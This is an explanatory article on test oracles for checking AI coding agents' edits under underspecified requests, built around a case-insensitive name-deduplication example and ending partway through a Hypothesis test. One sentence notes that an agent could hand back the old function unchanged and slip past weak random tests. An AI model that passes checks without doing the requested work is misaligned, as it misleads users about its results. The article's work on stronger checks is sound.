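# Checking AI coding agents' edits automatically when the intended behaviour is underspecified

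## What an oracle is and where its authority comes from

An AI coding agent is a program, built on a large language model (LLM), that reads a body of code, edits it and runs commands in response to a request in ordinary language. The request may be only a sentence or two, which is rarely enough to specify what the edited code should do on every input, so nobody has a complete description of the correct behaviour to check the edit against. Automatic checks have to rely on partial evidence: the wording of the request, the code before the edit, existing tests, and general rules such as "the program should not crash".

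Software testers faced this difficulty decades before there were agents, and the vocabulary comes from them. A test has four parts: an input, the program under test, its output, and an oracle, which is the rule, program or person that decides whether the output is correct. "Output" here covers anything a tester can observe, including changes to a database or the time a run takes. A tool can generate thousands of inputs and run the program on each, but the test still needs an oracle to judge each output. The oracle problem is the difficulty of finding a reliable one.

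*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) traces the term "test oracle" to Howden's *Theoretical and Empirical Studies of Program Testing* (1978). A few years after Howden's paper, Elaine Weyuker drew attention to programs that she called non-testable. People write these programs to find an answer that nobody knows, so they have no known answer to check the output against. For such programs Davis and Weyuker proposed a pseudo-oracle, a second version of the program that a different team writes independently, perhaps in a different programming language. If the two versions disagree on an input, at least one of them is wrong.

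Barr and colleagues surveyed 694 publications from 1978 to 2012. Of these, 317 concerned oracles that come from a formal specification, 245 concerned oracles that testers derive from other material, such as documentation or an earlier version of the program, and 76 concerned general signs of failure such as crashes. The remaining 56 dealt with cases where no automatic oracle exists and a person has to judge. The survey defines an oracle as a partial function from observed behaviour to true or false, which means it may return no verdict for some behaviours. This matters for short requests, which may settle the right behaviour on only some inputs. If a check still returns a verdict on every input, its verdicts on the other inputs are based on something other than the request.

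### A small edit with two readings

In an invented example, the names example, a Python function removes repeats from a list of names with the line `list(dict.fromkeys(names))`. A Python dictionary holds one entry for each distinct key, in the order the keys were first added, so the function returns one copy of each exact string. Given `["Ann", "Bo", "ann"]`, it returns all three names, because "Ann" and "ann" are different strings. A user then asks an agent to "treat names that differ only in case as duplicates".

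One of the two Anns must be removed, and the user did not say which. A reading is one complete interpretation of a request that fits everything the requester said. Reading A keeps the first spelling and returns `["Ann", "Bo"]`. Reading B keeps the last spelling, in the position of the first, and returns `["ann", "Bo"]`. A programmer can easily produce Reading B by accident. The expression `{n.lower(): n for n in names}` builds a dictionary from each lower-cased name to the name itself, and every repeat overwrites the stored spelling without changing its position. A user might also want Reading B if later entries correct earlier ones.

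Behaviour is unsettled when two reasonable readings differ on it. The result for `["Ann", "Bo", "ann"]` is therefore unsettled. Both readings give `["Ann", "Bo"]` for `["Ann", "Bo", "Ann"]`, as the old function did, so that result is settled.

A specification is an explicit, inspectable description of intended behaviour, in words or in a formal notation. Three kinds of condition do much of the work in specifications:

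- A precondition is a condition that inputs must meet before the code promises anything about its output. For the names function it might be that every item in the list is a string.
- A postcondition is a condition that the output must meet for every permitted input, for instance that no two names in the result differ only in case.
- An invariant must hold at every stable point of a program's run, such as before and after each operation. If the names lived in an address book that users add to and delete from, "no two stored names differ only in case" would have to hold after every addition and every deletion.

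A check can go wrong in two directions. False acceptance means passing an edit that is wrong, and false rejection means failing an edit that is right. A check that contained only the postcondition above would falsely accept a function that always returned an empty list, since an empty list has no two names in it that differ only in case. A check that demanded `["Ann", "Bo"]` would fail any edit that followed Reading B. Whether that is a false rejection depends on what the user wanted, and no amount of running the code will bring that to light. (A sound specification, in the sense used here, rejects no correct behaviour and a complete one rejects every incorrect behaviour; Barr and colleagues use the two words the other way round.)

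Both mistakes are common. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* describes oracles as heuristic devices, useful tools that sometimes point to the wrong decision, and reserves the word "authoritative" for an oracle that is always correct. Few testers ever have an authoritative oracle, but they can check what each verdict is based on.

### Seven sources of authority

Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, classify oracles by where their authority comes from. They define an oracle's authority as whatever one would point to when defending a pass or a fail. They distinguish seven sources, most of which have a counterpart in the survey by Barr and colleagues; the new one is the knowledge inside a language model. Before LLMs, Nardi and Damasceno had already classified oracles by the origin of the information they use.

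The verdict on the names example depends on which source a check uses. Suppose the agent has written code for Reading B, a separate reference program keeps the first spelling, and the user, when asked, says they want the first spelling too. On the input `["Ann", "Bo", "ann"]`, checks based on each source alone would treat the three candidate outputs as follows.

| Source of authority | `["Ann", "Bo", "ann"]` (no change) | `["Ann", "Bo"]` (Reading A) | `["ann", "Bo"]` (Reading B) |
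|---|---|---|---|
| Specification (the request) | rejects | accepts | accepts |
| Current implementation (the agent's code) | rejects | rejects | accepts |
| Separate reference | rejects | accepts | rejects |
| Prior version | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| The model's own knowledge | no fixed answer | no fixed answer | no fixed answer |
| A person's criteria | rejects | accepts | rejects |
| Implicit signs (no crash) | accepts | accepts | accepts |

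**Specification.** Mughal and Bilal do not count bare task instructions as specifications, such as "write assertions for this method", which direct the work without describing what the program should do. The user's sentence about duplicates does describe behaviour, so it counts by their rule, even though it is incomplete. A check based on it can show that the unchanged output is wrong but cannot choose between the readings. It also misses any error in the description itself. If the user wrote "case" but was also thinking of stray spaces, a check on the wording will pass code that keeps "Ann" and "Ann " as two people. Specifications can also be out of date, and Barr and colleagues remark that this happens quickly where specifications exist at all. If a docstring (the description that programmers attach to a function) left over from before the edit promised "one copy of each exact string",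 it would describe the old behaviour, and a check based on it would reject both readings.

**Current implementation.** Some tools read the existing code and write tests that record what it does. Run on the agent's edit, such a tool records `["ann", "Bo"]` as the expected output, and the edit passes, as it would have with any other output. These tests can reveal when a later change alters the behaviour, but they cannot detect a fault that was already in the code when the tool ran. Mughal and Bilal put existing test suites under the same heading because the systems they reviewed treat the tests as a record of what the code does. They add that a test can carry an independent requirement, and where a study showed this, they recorded a specification as a secondary source. A test in the old suite that expects both "Ann" and "ann" to remain may express a deliberate decision, or it may only record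 what the old code did. In either case, it will fail every edit that does what the user asked.

A **separate reference** is a second implementation that supplies the expected output, as in Davis and Weyuker's pseudo-oracle. When the two programs disagree, either may be wrong, and in the names example neither need be. Agreement is stronger evidence the more independent the two programs are. Mughal and Bilal rank an independently developed reference above a comparison among existing implementations. Their lowest-ranked option is the recent practice of having an LLM write several implementations and treating the majority output as correct. If four out of five such programs keep the first spelling, the tester has learned what the model tends to write, which may not be what the user wants. The comparison cannot detect faults that the reference shares with the edit, and an agent and its checker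 can share many of them.

**Prior version.** An edit always has a version that came before it, and regression testing, the practice of re-running old tests after a change, relies on the assumption that the old version was right about whatever the change was not meant to touch. Barr and colleagues write out what happens when the requirements themselves change. Let $D_i$ be the oracle for the old version and $\Delta D$ the rule for the new behaviour. Then the oracle for the new version is

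$$D_{i+1}(\alpha) = \begin{cases} \Delta D(\alpha) & \text{if } \alpha \in \mathrm{dom}(\Delta D) \\ D_i(\alpha) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $\alpha$ is an observed run of the program and $\mathrm{dom}(\Delta D)$ is the set of runs that the new rule covers. In the names example the new rule covers lists in which two different strings match once case is ignored. On every other list the old function remains an excellent oracle, and comparison with it would catch an edit that sorted the names or turned "Bo" into "bo" along the way. On the lists that the rule does cover, the old function rejects everything the user might have wanted. And because $\Delta D$ is the very thing on which the two readings disagree, the formula locates the missing information without supplying it. Faults that the old version already had pass through unnoticed.

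**The model's own knowledge.** An LLM can judge an output without consulting any external source. Code that removes duplicates commonly keeps the first occurrence, so a model may well favour Reading A, but there is no document behind that preference for a sceptic to inspect. Mughal and Bilal call this the least anchored option because the judgement can be wrong with no sign that it is. The model will tend to miss errors wherever the project departs from common practice.

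If the model first writes down a rule, such as "keep the first spelling", and a program then checks the output against it, the oracle becomes specification-derived in the review's terms. The two categories differ in whether anyone can inspect the description, regardless of who wrote it. Writing the rule down helps because the user can now read it and object to it, but until the user does so, the rule is still the model's guess.

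**A person's criteria.** Only a person can settle the unsettled case outright, because the user can be shown the two outputs and asked which is right. If the answer goes into the docstring, it becomes a specification that later checks can use without asking again. But asking people is expensive, and Nardi and Damasceno describe human oracles as slow and error-prone too. Barr and colleagues report an experiment by Staats and colleagues in which people classified invariants that a tool called Daikon had inferred from runs of Java programs, and they misclassified half of the incorrect ones. People also judge only the cases they are shown, so a user who sees only `["Ann", "Bo", "Ann"]` will approve either edit.

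**Implicit signs.** Crashes, hangs and malformed output are faults in nearly every program, so an implicit oracle can check for them without knowledge of the task. All three outputs in the table pass. But suppose some lists contain Python's empty value `None`. The old function handled it, whereas code that calls `n.lower()` on every item will crash, and an implicit oracle will catch that. If the precondition says that every item is a string, however, the crash doesn't violate the function's contract, and Barr and colleagues note that for some systems a crash is acceptable or even desired. An implicit oracle cannot detect a wrong answer that is well formed and returned normally, such as the empty list.

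### Source and mechanism

Identical checks can get their authority from different sources. The assertion `result == ["Ann", "Bo"]` might come from the user's answer, a reference program, or a model's guess. Mughal and Bilal therefore separate an oracle's source of authority from its form (an assertion, an expected value, or a required relation between two runs) and from its mechanism (how pass or fail is computed).

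An oracle's mechanism, such as an LLM judge, does not determine where its authority comes from. Suppose an LLM judge is given the user's request and the three outputs from the table. It rejects the unchanged list and can quote the request in support. It also prefers Reading A to Reading B, but can quote nothing to support that preference. A developer has good reason to act on the rejection and hardly any to act on the preference, even though both come from the same model in the same run. Sources of authority also vary across the reviewed studies. Of the 22 studies that use an LLM judge, nine rely mainly on the model's own knowledge, eight on a specification, three on a person's criteria, one on a prior version and one on the current implementation. Running assertions, the most common mechanism with 56 studies, is used with six of the seven sources.

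According to the review, the kind of source an oracle relies on limits how far anyone should trust its verdict. The review acknowledges that this is a conceptual claim: "trust" means the independent basis for a verdict, and nobody has shown that checks with a better basis make fewer mistakes. The limit also applies to the kind of source, not the particular document, so a careless specification can be a worse guide than a well-tested reference program. For a developer deciding whether to accept an edit, the classification is most useful for finding out which errors a passing check could not have detected, and much less useful as a ranking.

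### How often checks do without a specification

The evidence on current practice comes from the same review, for which Mughal and Bilal searched three bibliographic databases for peer-reviewed work, published from January 2021 to May 2026, in which an LLM supplies or helps to determine a test oracle. The search returned 2,436 records, 2,245 of them unique. An LLM, Claude Opus 4.8, screened the titles and abstracts and kept 178. Two authors then screened those by hand, along with 207 of the records the model had rejected, without seeing the model's decisions. After they read the remaining papers in full, 54 studies were left, and following citations to and from these added 29 more, for a total of 83. The field is young, with 81% of the studies dating from 2025 or later.

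A specification is the main source of authority in 35 of the 83 studies, and it is usually written in ordinary language, such as a docstring or a requirement. The current implementation is the main source in 17 studies, the model's own knowledge in another 17, a person's criteria in seven, a separate reference in five and a prior version in two. No study relies mainly on implicit signs. Just over half of the studies (42) reach their verdicts without an external specification.

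The majority is narrow. From the one relevant record found among the 207 rejects, the review estimates that its screening lost about four studies that belonged in the set. If all four rested on specifications, the majority would become a narrow minority. Sorting the studies by source also involves judgement, and two rounds of coding agreed on the main source in 40 of 48 studies from the database search and 25 of 29 from the citation search. Neither problem changes the broader result that a large share of these checks work without any description of what the program is for. Such checks can therefore run on an edit when the user has given only a one-line request, but this does not show that their verdicts are right. Where the intended behaviour is unsettled, a verdict based on the code or the model amounts to choosing an interpretation for the user.

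The review found just two studies that use prior versions, even though an edit has a prior version to compare against. It left out work in which a conventional program does the comparing and the LLM only supplies inputs, so the count shows only how rarely researchers have built an LLM's oracle around the old code. Comparing old and new versions is a long-established practice. The row for implicit signs is empty for the same reason, since detecting a crash does not take a language model.

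Among studies of these oracles, 38 report assertions too weak to catch the faults they should, and 11 report assertions so strict that they reject correct behaviour. False acceptance therefore looks like the more common problem, although Mughal and Bilal caution that how often authors report a failure may not match how often it happens. The evaluation methods are another reason for caution, because researchers in 52 studies judged their oracle by comparing it with one already known to be right, while researchers in only 13 planted faults in the program to see whether the oracle caught them.

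## Finding what the request leaves open

Checking an edit starts with sorting the program's behaviour into what must change, what must stay the same and what the request leaves open. In the names example, the output for `["Ann", "Bo", "ann"]` must change and the output for `["Ann", "Bo"]` must stay the same. The request leaves open whether to keep "Ann" or "ann" in the first output, but that output must contain "Bo" and exactly one Ann. A check can therefore reject a result with both Anns or neither, while accepting either spelling.

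The user's sentence also leaves open whether "straße" (street) and "STRASSE" differ only in case. German writers usually capitalise ß as SS, but whether the two strings match depends on how the code compares them. Python's `lower()` turns "STRASSE" into "strasse" and leaves "straße" unchanged, so a function that compares lower-cased strings keeps both. Python's `casefold()`, which is designed for caseless comparison, turns both into "strasse", so a function that uses it keeps only one. The old output has to change only if the strings match, so it is unclear whether this input belongs with those whose output should change or those whose output should stay the same.

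Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Clarity Is Not Assumed*, put the idea of unsettled behaviour into a formula. A request $R$ is ambiguous for the purpose of writing code when it has two plausible interpretations $I$ and $I'$ and some input $x$ such that

$$F_I(x) \neq F_{I'}(x)$$

where $F_I(x)$ is the output that interpretation $I$ requires for $x$. By this definition, loose wording does no harm unless it changes an output somewhere, and anyone who claims that a request is ambiguous should be able to produce the input. Yang and colleagues sort ambiguities by whether they come from a word, the grammar, a phrase or a missing detail. The surviving spelling is a missing detail, while the trouble with ß comes from the word "case".

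### What each piece of evidence can settle

The request makes clear that names differing only in case are duplicates. An example would make more of the intended behaviour clear, and *Automated Repair of Ambiguous Problem Descriptions for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2025) treats examples in a request as possible evidence of intentions that the text leaves out. But an example can fit several readings. If the user had added that `["Ann", "ann"]` should give `["Ann"]`, they might want to keep the first spelling or the capitalised one. An example with the names in the opposite order would be needed to distinguish the two.

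A linked discussion can show the purpose of a request. Suppose the request links to a bug report in which a colleague complains that an import from an old system added every customer again in capitals. The complaint is evidence against keeping "ANN". It supports Reading A if the imported names come last in the list, but if they come first, Reading A keeps the spellings the colleague complained about. A discussion may also contain proposals that the team later dropped, so it matters who wrote a comment and whether anyone with authority over the decision agreed.

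The old code rules out an otherwise reasonable reading of the request. Lahiri (2026) points out in *Intent Formalization* that "remove duplicates" can mean keeping one copy of each item, so that `[1,2,3,2,4]` becomes `[1,2,3,4]`, or dropping every item that occurs more than once, which gives `[1,3,4]`. Someone who asks for a new function could want either. In the names example, the old function already keeps one copy, and the user asked only for a wider notion of "duplicate", so an edit that removed both Anns would be wrong. The old code is much weaker evidence about which spelling to keep. All the copies it merged were identical, so nobody could have noticed which one it kept. Code elsewhere in the project may help more. For example, if the login page looks users up with `casefold()`, it already treats "ß" and "ss" as the same.

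An existing test can settle cases its author didn't consider. Suppose an old test requires the function to keep both "Weiß" and "Weiss", which are different German surnames. The request doesn't override this test, because neither name is in capitals. "Weiss" and "WEISS" differ only in case, so they have to match. If "Weiß" also matched "WEISS", the function would group all three together and merge the two surnames that the test keeps apart. The test therefore implies that "Weiß" doesn't match "WEISS", and by the same rule "straße" doesn't match "STRASSE". Without such a test, this reasoning still leads to a better question for the user. Few users have an opinion about case folding, but a user with German customers will know whether Herr Weiß and Herr Weiss are the same person.

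Documentation settles a point when it describes the behaviour directly, as a docstring containing "each name as first entered" would. Convention favours Reading A, but it is weaker evidence because it reflects only what people usually want. Conventions conflict on ß, because programmers have good reason to use `casefold()` when comparing text without regard to case, but people who keep lists of German names have good reason to avoid it. Reading A is therefore the more likely choice for the spelling, and ß is still open unless the project has a test or rule about it.

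### The limit on an automatic verdict

Suppose two users send the same sentence about the same code, with the same tests, documents and discussion, but one wants to keep the first spelling and the other wants to keep the last. Let $E$ be all the evidence about the user's intention and $p$ the edit, which follows Reading B in both cases. An automatic oracle computes its verdict from $E$ and $p$, so it gives the same verdict for both users. That verdict is either a false acceptance for the user who wanted the first spelling or a false rejection for the user who wanted the last.

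If a check uses only $E$ and $p$, it doesn't help to run the edit on more inputs, use a more capable model, write a formal proof or take a vote among several judges. An oracle that flips a coin is equally likely to be wrong for either user.

Now suppose that a share $u$ of requests have two equally likely readings given all the evidence, and that the edit follows just one of them. An oracle that must accept or reject is wrong in half of these cases. Even if it judges every other case perfectly, its overall error rate is at least

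$$u \cdot \tfrac{1}{2} + (1-u)\cdot 0 = \tfrac{u}{2}$$

With $u = 20\%$, the oracle errs in at least 10% of all cases.

The argument holds only if all its conditions are met. The bound covers only edits that are right on one reading and wrong on the other. An edit that returns an empty list is wrong on both readings, so an oracle can safely reject it. The "all the evidence" condition is also demanding. If a check uses the request but ignores the linked discussion, many cases will look undecidable even though reading the discussion would settle them.

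The readings also have to be equally likely, and convention often makes one more likely. If $q$ is the probability, given the evidence, that the edit is right, the best available verdict is wrong with probability $\min(q, 1-q)$. The bound then becomes $u \cdot \min(q, 1-q)$, if $q$ is the same in all the unsettled cases. When nine in ten users who write such a sentence want the first spelling, a share $u$ of 20% adds only 2 percentage points to the error rate. But the nine-in-ten figure has to be true of the users, and a model's confidence in a convention is not evidence that it is. The remaining errors are also unevenly spread, because an oracle that always follows the convention gives the wrong verdict every time to a user who wants the last spelling.

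An oracle can avoid the bound by giving no verdict, which its definition as a partial function allows. With $u = 20\%$, it could avoid all the forced errors by leaving one case in five undecided. The other way to avoid the bound is to ask the user, whose answer becomes part of $E$. The evidence then differs between the two users, so an ordinary check can distinguish their cases.

### Letting candidate edits disagree

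A tool has to find what a request leaves open before it can ask a useful question about it. Asking a model whether a request is ambiguous works poorly. Yang and colleagues tested this on pairs of clear and deliberately ambiguous requests. In one set of tasks, Claude 3.5 flagged 97% of the requests in which they had made a word ambiguous, but only about half of the requests it flagged were ambiguous, roughly the same share as if it had flagged every request. *Ambig-SWE* (2025) also reports that models have difficulty telling underspecified requests from complete ones. Yang and colleagues tested models released between March 2023 and January 2025, so newer ones may do better.

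A more mechanical method uses the definition of ambiguity directly. A tool asks an LLM for several candidate edits, runs them all on many inputs and looks for an input on which they disagree. In the names example, four candidates might be:

- **first/lower**, which compares lower-cased names and keeps the first spelling;
- **last/lower**, which compares lower-cased names and keeps the last spelling;
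- **first/casefold**, which compares names with `casefold()` and keeps the first spelling;
- **all-lower**, which converts every name to lower case and then removes repeats.

| Input | first/lower | last/lower | first/casefold | all-lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `["Ann", "Bo"]` | `["Ann", "Bo"]` | `["Ann", "Bo"]` | `["Ann", "Bo"]` | `["ann", "bo"]` |
| `["Ann", "Bo", "ann"]` | `["Ann", "Bo"]` | `["ann", "Bo"]` | `["Ann", "Bo"]` | `["ann", "bo"]` |
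| `["straße", "STRASSE"]` | `["straße", "STRASSE"]` | `["straße", "STRASSE"]` | `["straße"]` | `["straße", "strasse"]` |

The tool doesn't need to ask the user about the disagreement on `["Ann", "Bo"]`. That output must stay as it was, so all-lower is faulty and the tool can discard it. The other two rows show the two open points, each with an input and competing outputs that the tool can show the user.

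Programs can also disagree because of ordinary bugs, so a tool has to check each difference against the evidence before raising it with anyone. Yang and colleagues measured how often two programs that a model wrote for the same request had different test results. On one set of tasks, the rate for GPT-4 was 28% with ambiguous requests and 14% with clear ones, and for DeepSeek-V3 it was 17% and 7%. Ambiguity roughly doubled the disagreement, but a good deal of it occurred even when requests were clear.

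### Turning disagreements into questions

Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, built a system called TiCoder that chooses such questions. An LLM writes a set of candidate functions and a set of tests, each of which pairs an input with a proposed output. TiCoder runs every test on every candidate. For a test $t$, let $G_t^+$ be the set of candidates that pass and $G_t^-$ the set that fail. TiCoder gives the test the score

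$$s(t) = \frac{\min(|G_t^+|, |G_t^-|)}{\max(|G_t^+|, |G_t^-|)}$$

or zero if both sets are empty. A test that splits the candidates evenly scores 1, and one that they all pass scores 0. TiCoder shows the user the test with the highest score and asks whether it fits what they want. If the user answers "pass", TiCoder removes the candidates that give a different output, and if the user answers "fail", it removes the candidates that give the proposed one. The user can also answer "undefined", which means that the function promises nothing for this input, and then every candidate stays. After a few rounds, TiCoder returns the approved tests and the surviving candidates, ranked by how many of the generated tests they pass.

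Once all-lower is eliminated, three candidates remain: first/lower, first/casefold and last/lower. A test that expects `["Ann", "Bo"]` for `["Ann", "Bo", "ann"]` passes on the first two and fails on last/lower, so it scores 1/2. If the user approves this test, last/lower is eliminated. A test that expects `["straße"]` for `["straße", "STRASSE"]` then passes on first/casefold and fails on first/lower, so the user's answer leaves one candidate.

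If the user rejects the test about Ann, only last/lower remains. No test can split a single candidate, so the test about ß scores 0, and the user receives a function that keeps "straße" and "STRASSE" apart without being asked about it. No candidate suits a user who wanted the last spelling and also wanted ß to match "ss". The method finds open points only among the readings that the candidates cover. Sampling new candidates after each answer would help, as would asking the LLM to write code for less likely readings.

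Fakhoury and colleagues tested the idea on 15 people. For each of three small Python tasks, participants had to say which of several AI-written functions was correct, if any. In the control condition, they saw five functions, four of them faulty. In the pass/fail condition, they first judged two tests, and TiCoder removed the functions that contradicted their answers. In a third condition, they supplied the expected outputs themselves. On average, participants answered correctly 40% of the time in the control condition, 84% with pass/fail questions and 64% when they supplied outputs. Only the rise to 84% was statistically significant. Participants reported less mental effort in both TiCoder conditions, and the differences in time were not significant.

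The jump from 40% to 84% is large, but the study tested something narrower than finding out what a user wants. Fakhoury and colleagues gave participants clear task descriptions, so they already knew the intended behaviour and only had to recognise it. TiCoder also left those who judged the tests correctly with three or four functions to inspect instead of five, which by itself makes choosing easier. The group was also small. Lahiri describes it as 15 professional developers, but the study's participant list has six people from industry and nine from academia.

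One task was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, starting from 0. Everyone who saw the proposed answer 0 for the list `[1,2,4,6]` approved it, whereas half of those who had to supply the answer wrongly wrote 3. People find it easier to recognise a correct output than to work one out, but Fakhoury and colleagues warn that if TiCoder had proposed 3, some participants might have approved it. A wrong answer removes every correct candidate, so the option to skip a question is important.

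For a larger test, Fakhoury and colleagues replaced the user with a program that answered from the reference solution. They used two collections of short Python exercises, MBPP and HumanEval. On MBPP, GPT-4-32k's first-ranked function was correct for 67% of tasks when no questions were asked, 82% after one pass/fail question and 84% after five. Most of the benefit came from the first question. The simulated user never makes a mistake, so these results are an upper limit on what real users would achieve.

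Users also have to be able to answer the agent's questions. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) removed information from real issues (bug reports and feature requests) in open-source projects, and an agent's success rate fell from 43.8% to 23.7%. They then had models question a simulated user who had the full issue. The answerable questions tended to be about behaviour users can observe, and the unanswerable ones about the program's internal state. For example, a user can say whether a list should show "Ann" or "ann", but often can't say which key a dictionary should use. Asking more questions often failed to improve the results or even made them worse. A small model they trained to ask relevant, answerable questions did as well as GPT-5 while asking an average of 3.0 questions per issue, compared with GPT-5's 5.1.

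Vijayvargiya and colleagues also estimated which kinds of information were most closely associated with the agent's success. Error details had the strongest association and expected behaviour a much weaker one, although the estimates were too uncertain for a firm ranking. An error message helps an agent find a fault, but a checker most needs to know the expected behaviour, so questions that help an agent finish its work may not help anyone judge it.

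### When the candidates agree and are all wrong

Disagreement between candidates is good evidence of a problem. Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation*, prove a simple relation. Let $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ be two programs that a model writes independently for the same task, $X$ a random input and $f^*$ the function that the user wants. Wherever the programs disagree, at least one of them must differ from $f^*$, so

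$$P(\pi_1(X) \neq \pi_2(X)) \le P(\pi_1(X) \neq f^*(X)) + P(\pi_2(X) \neq f^*(X)) = 2\,\mathcal{E}$$

where $\mathcal{E}$ is the model's error rate on the task. The error rate is therefore at least half the disagreement rate. If half of an agent's candidates keep the first spelling and half keep the last, two random candidates disagree half of the time on `["Ann", "Bo", "ann"]`, which puts the error rate on that input at 25% or more whichever spelling the user wants. (It is actually 50%.) This bound resembles $u/2$, but it concerns how often the programs are wrong, while $u/2$ concerns how often a verdict on them is wrong.

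When the candidates agree, the lower bound is zero even if they are all wrong. Valentin and colleagues generated ten programs per task with each of 16 models and ran them on 1,000 inputs. Among the tasks where they found any errors, the programs disagreed on 69% in MBPP and 66% in HumanEval, so comparing candidates would have revealed nothing in about a third of these tasks. With GPT-4o on MBPP, the detection rate rose from 40% with two programs to 72% with ten and 81% with fifty, but fifty programs cost five times as much as ten.

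Missing requirements make this worse, because every candidate starts from the same incomplete request. Haing, Vidra and Setty (2026), in *DevIntent*, measured how often code passes the tests it was written for and still violates an intention that nobody stated. They took 49 exercises from HumanEval+, an extended version of HumanEval, and wrote a full description of each. They then removed some of the constraints to make an ambiguous prompt and turned each removed constraint into a hidden test. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 received only the ambiguous prompt and one visible test, and each wrote five solutions per exercise. For each exercise, the Intent Violation Rate is

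$$\mathrm{IVR} = \frac{\text{solutions that pass the visible test but fail a hidden one}}{\text{solutions that pass the visible test}}$$

and the overall figure is the average over the exercises that had at least one solution to count. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed the visible tests 94.3% of the time and had an average rate of 54.5%. GPT-4.1 passed 92.7% and had a rate of 63.5%. With so few exercises the uncertainty is wide (the 95% intervals run from 40% to 68% and from 50% to 77%), so the difference between the models may be chance.

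Within an exercise, the counted solutions almost always either all violated the hidden intention or all satisfied it. This was true in 45 of 47 exercises for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 42 of 46 for GPT-4.1. One ambiguous prompt asked for the unique elements of a list, and the hidden constraint was that they should be in ascending order. The visible test used the list `[-2,4,4,6,6]`, which is already in order, so a function could pass without sorting. Every solution that passed it failed the hidden test. Another exercise had the same constraint but asked for the prime factors of a number, and the solutions met it because the usual method of factorising produces the factors in ascending order. In both exercises all five solutions had the same result, so a tool that compared them for signs of this constraint would have found no difference to ask about.

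Some of the hidden constraints were impossible to guess from the prompt. In one exercise the prompt asked for a function that swaps the case of each letter, and the full description added that a string without letters should come back reversed. This is the plainest case of the limit argument, because a user who wants the reversal and one who doesn't would write the same prompt, and convention strongly favours no reversal. Haing and colleagues removed constraints from every exercise on purpose, and one person judged what the intention was, so their rates can't be used to estimate how often real requests are ambiguous or to set $u$. They do show that five matching solutions and a passing test are weak evidence about anything the prompt left out.

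Candidates from several models should disagree more often than candidates from any one model, and Yang and colleagues found this on ambiguous versions of realistic programming tasks, where 57% of cross-model pairs had different test results. But the rate for the clear versions was 51%, so a tool that uses several models will have many more ordinary faults to sort out. Models that have all learned the same convention will also agree on it. If every candidate in the names example used `lower()`, comparing them would not reveal the question about ß, however many models the tool used.

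### Writing the intention down

Lahiri uses the term "intent gap" for the distance between what a user means and what a program does. Software has always had this gap, but he argues that AI widens it because models write code faster than people can review it, and because the code looks right even when it isn't. He proposes intent formalization, which means automatically translating an informal request into specifications that a machine can check. The simplest specifications are single tests. More thorough ones include postconditions and invariants checked while the program runs, then logical conditions that a verifier proves for all inputs, and finally specialised languages in which the specification is complete enough to generate the code.

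The case for this is that a specification is usually easier to inspect than the code, and it can be partial. A team can start with a few tests at the points where different models would write different code, as TiCoder does, and write proofs only where the code needs that reliability. Lahiri, one of TiCoder's developers, acknowledges that most of the supporting results come from small benchmark problems, and that sampling candidates to find the ambiguous points takes a lot of computation for large pieces of code. He also lists the intent behind changes to existing software as an open problem, and such changes are most of what agents work on.

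A harder problem is deciding whether the specification is right. Lahiri writes that there is "no oracle for specification correctness other than the user". If an LLM writes the specification from the same evidence $E$ as the edit, the limit argument applies to the specification too. In the names example, the LLM might write a postcondition that each surviving name is the first spelling in the list, and a verifier could then prove that the edit satisfies it. That proof would not help a user who wanted the last spelling.

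Tests and other project documents can expose some bad specifications automatically. Lahiri wants better measures of this kind, but he treats them as stand-ins for the user. The user's approval is worth little unless the user sees the specification's consequences. A postcondition that contains `casefold()` is precise, and a user who has never thought about ß will approve it, but would probably object to an example in which a customer named Weiß disappears from the customer list.

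### When there is nobody to ask

The user often can't answer an agent's questions, because the agent is working overnight or the request's author has left. Another LLM that has only the request and the code can't replace the user, because it can't add anything to $E$. Its answers are guesses about the user, so they don't change the limit. Researchers do have an LLM play the user when they test how well agents ask questions. In *SWE-Clar* (2026), an LLM client answers the coding agent's questions about missing requirements, and another LLM reviews each reply before the agent sees it. This works because the client has the complete requirements.

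A check can still enforce everything that is settled and skip the spelling and ß, but the agent has to choose some behaviour for both because the function must return something. For the spelling, convention is a reasonable guide and probably favours keeping the first. Where conventions conflict, it makes sense to compare the damage from each mistake. Wrongly keeping both "Weiß" and "WEISS" leaves a duplicate that the user can see and delete, whereas wrongly merging "Weiß" and "Weiss" drops a customer from the list, possibly unnoticed for months. That favours `lower()` over `casefold()` here, although no evidence shows that the user would agree. The agent should record both choices next to the edit, each with an example input and its current output, so that a later reader can overrule them.

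## Generating inputs that exercise the edit

A tool that checks the names function has to run it on lists of names, but most lists don't exercise the edit. The old function, Reading A and Reading B all return the same result on `["Ann", "Bo"]`, for example. Only a list with two spellings of one name can show whether the agent did what the user asked. A program may generate thousands of inputs without ever producing such a list, though a person could type one in a few seconds.

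Suppose a generator builds each name from eight random letters. The probability that two such names match when case is ignored is

$$\frac{1}{26^8} \approx 4.8 \times 10^{-12}$$

or about 5 in a trillion. A list of ten names contains 45 pairs, which raises the chance to about 2 in 10 billion per list, so even a million lists would almost certainly contain no match. An agent could hand back the old function unchanged and this generator would not expose it.

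A better generator copies one of the names, flips the case of its letters and inserts the copy somewhere in the list, so that every list contains a match and exercises the edit. Drawing from fewer possible values also helps, since two random one-letter names match once in 26 tries on average. *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (Naziri, Qin and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of the PostgreSQL database that limits values in this way. The feature under test treats tied rows specially, so the generator draws the sorting key from five numbers and an empty value, which makes ties common.

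### Property-based testing and shrinking

A property-based test generates many inputs and checks a general condition on each. The method comes from QuickCheck, a library that Claessen and Hughes published in 2000 for the Haskell language, and the best-known Python equivalent is Hypothesis. These libraries supply generators for common types such as numbers, text and lists, which a programmer combines into generators for more particular inputs. In Hypothesis, a test of the names function, here called `dedupe`, might look like this:

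```python
from hypothesis import given, strategies as st

name = st.text(alphabet="abcdefghijklmnopqrstuvwxyz", min_size=1, max_size=8)

@st.composite
def list_with_case_variant(draw):
    names = draw(st.lists(name, min_size=1))
    copy = draw(st.sampled_from(names)).swapcase()
    names.insert(draw(st.integers(0, len(names))), copy)
    return names

@given(list_with_case_variant())
def test_no_case_duplicates(names):
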